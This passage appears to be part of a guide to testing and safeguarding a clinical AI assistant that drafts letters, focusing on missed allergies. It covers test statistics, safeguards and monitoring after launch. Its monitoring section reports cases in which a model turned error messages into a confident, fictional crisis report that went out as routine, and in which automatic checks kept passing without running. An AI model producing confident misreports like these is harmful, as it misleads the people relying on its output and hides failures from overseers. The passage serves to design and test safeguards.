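With no failures in $n$ tests, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For example, 3,000 clean tests support a rate below 0.1 per cent. A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the same claim to about 4,740. The tests must be independent, so running one record 3,000 times doesn't count as 3,000 tests.

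The result holds only for inputs like those in the test. A random sample of 3,000 letters would include about 150 in which an allergy matters, and only 12 of those would draw on long records. If the assistant omitted the allergy from 1 per cent of such letters, there would still be an 89 per cent chance that all 12 were correct. Finding no omissions in 12 letters rules out only omission rates above 22 per cent.

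The number of tests each trigger needs depends on how often it occurs. If a trigger occurs in $E$ relevant letters a year and the hospital tolerates $m$ resulting omissions a year, the omission rate in those letters must stay below $m/E$. Showing this takes $3E/m$ tests with no omissions. The table uses $m=1$ and counts omissions before anyone checks the letter. The last two frequencies in the table are further assumptions.

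| Trigger | Relevant letters a year | Highest tolerable rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short record | 9,200 | 0.011% | 27,600 |
| Long record | 800 | 0.125% | 2,400 |
| Misspelt allergy | 200 | 0.5% | 600 |
| One troublesome brand name | 1 | 100% | 3 |

Rare triggers such as the brand name need their own tests. The name occurs in one in 10,000 relevant letters, so even a random sample of 3,000 relevant letters would have a 74 per cent chance of missing it. If the name causes a fault every time it appears, three tests with letters that contain it would almost certainly reveal the fault.

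The model in this example would fail. In 2,400 tests with long records, it would omit the allergy about 24 times. More testing cannot fix these omissions, so the hospital needs a safeguard outside the model.

Real records make the best test material. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests "silent mode" trials for model checkers, in which the software processes real cases but nobody sees or uses its output. The hospital could run the assistant this way while doctors continue to write the letters. At about 27 relevant letters a day, it would have 3,000 tests in less than four months. Collecting 2,400 long records would take three years, so the hospital has to create those by artificially lengthening shorter ones.

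### Comparing the safeguards

These are the omissions left each year if the hospital uses only one safeguard. The effectiveness of each is an assumption.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Omissions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.2 |
| Pharmacist who trusts the draft | Catches 30% | 12.0 |
| Length cap | Staff write the long-record letters and omit 0.1% of allergies | 10.0 |
| Second copy of the model | Catches 50% | 8.6 |
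| Pharmacist who compares letter and record | Catches 90% | 1.7 |
| Ordinary software copies the allergy field | The field contains 90% of the allergies that matter | 1.7 |

**Copying by software** is the best starting point because the model doesn't write the allergy line, so a misspelling, a long record or a doctor's mistaken remark can't affect it. The program should put the allergies in a fixed place in the letter. If it only searched the draft for the word "penicillin", it would also accept a letter that mentioned only a course of penicillin. Copying misses an allergy that appears only in the notes, for example as a rash after Augmentin. The model probably also makes the most mistakes on these entries, so the figure of 1.7 may be too optimistic.

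A length cap removes the riskiest letters but leaves staff to write 16,000 a year, which would take about 2,700 hours at ten minutes each.

In **a blind check**, a model lists the allergies from the record without seeing the draft or the doctor's words. This can catch allergies missing from the allergy field. One reason to hide the draft is that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in text from elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured an average rate of 64.5 per cent for this blind spot, in models that are now old. Hiding the draft does not help with difficulties in the record itself.

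A more general detector would also look for other omissions. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a small model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences doctors include when they summarize a patient's record. A language model then checked whether the 100 highest-ranked sentences appeared in the AI's summary. In 24 of 25 summaries, two clinicians both confirmed at least one omission that this method had found. When a language model also did the ranking, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 12 of 25 summaries.

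At 3 to 13 cents a summary, the detector would cost the hospital between $6,000 and $26,000 a year. But both clinicians confirmed only 71 of its 250 warnings, and Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions it missed. It also learns from the narrative part of the summary, so it may rank allergies low if doctors usually list them in a separate section.

Combining safeguards helps less than you would expect from multiplying their separate effects. If software that copies in the allergies leaves 1.7 omissions a year and the pharmacist catches 90 per cent of those, 0.17 a year remain. But a pharmacist who knows that software fills in the allergies may stop looking for others in the notes, and would then catch a smaller share.

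### What monitoring overlooks

After launch, the hospital also has to notice when a safeguard stops working. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The system had 4,286 tests and 827 automatic checks, which kept passing during most of the failures. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught about 70 per cent of them.

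In one case, a malformed character made a request fail, and a logging mistake put the error messages where the next step expected data. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it out as a routine report. In another, 67 of the automatic checks passed for months without running anything, because the program looked for their code in the wrong field. In a third, diagnostic tools returned nothing because they lacked permission to access certain files, and the system recorded the empty result as normal.

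The last of these could easily happen in the hospital. If the copying program loses its permission to read the allergy field, it receives an empty list, inserts nothing and sends the letter. At 10,000 relevant letters a year, about 15 would go out without the allergy in 13 hours and more than 1,600 in 60 days, unless the model had included it elsewhere. A single fault that raises no error could therefore do far more damage than the model's 17 scattered omissions.

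Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the automatic checks already in place would have fully prevented none of them, while checks added afterwards would block 13 from recurring. The zero partly reflects how the cases were selected, because a failure that the checks prevented would never have become an incident. The study covers one system with one unusually attentive owner, so the 70 per cent may not apply elsewhere. The individual cases are more useful evidence because they show how a check can fail while reporting success.

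Wu proposes introducing faults on purpose to check that the system catches them. Each morning, the hospital could send through a test letter with its allergy removed and confirm that the comparison program blocks it. The program should also treat "no answer from the database" differently from "no allergies". The hospital could also count the letters that list an allergy each day, because a count of zero would almost certainly mean that something had broken.

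Someone should also check finished letters against the records. A reader who picks 30 letters a week at random would see only about 78 relevant ones a year and would probably never find an omission. If all 30 were relevant, the reader would find two or three of the 17 omissions. That is too few to protect patients, but the reader would notice within a week if the allergy line had disappeared from every letter.

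Any allergy omission that a family doctor reports deserves an investigation. If the hospital expects 1.7 omissions a year to get through, five or more would occur by chance in only about 3 per cent of years, so five reports in a year would suggest that one of the assumptions is wrong. Fewer than five would be weak reassurance, because a family doctor can report a missing allergy only after learning about it from another source.
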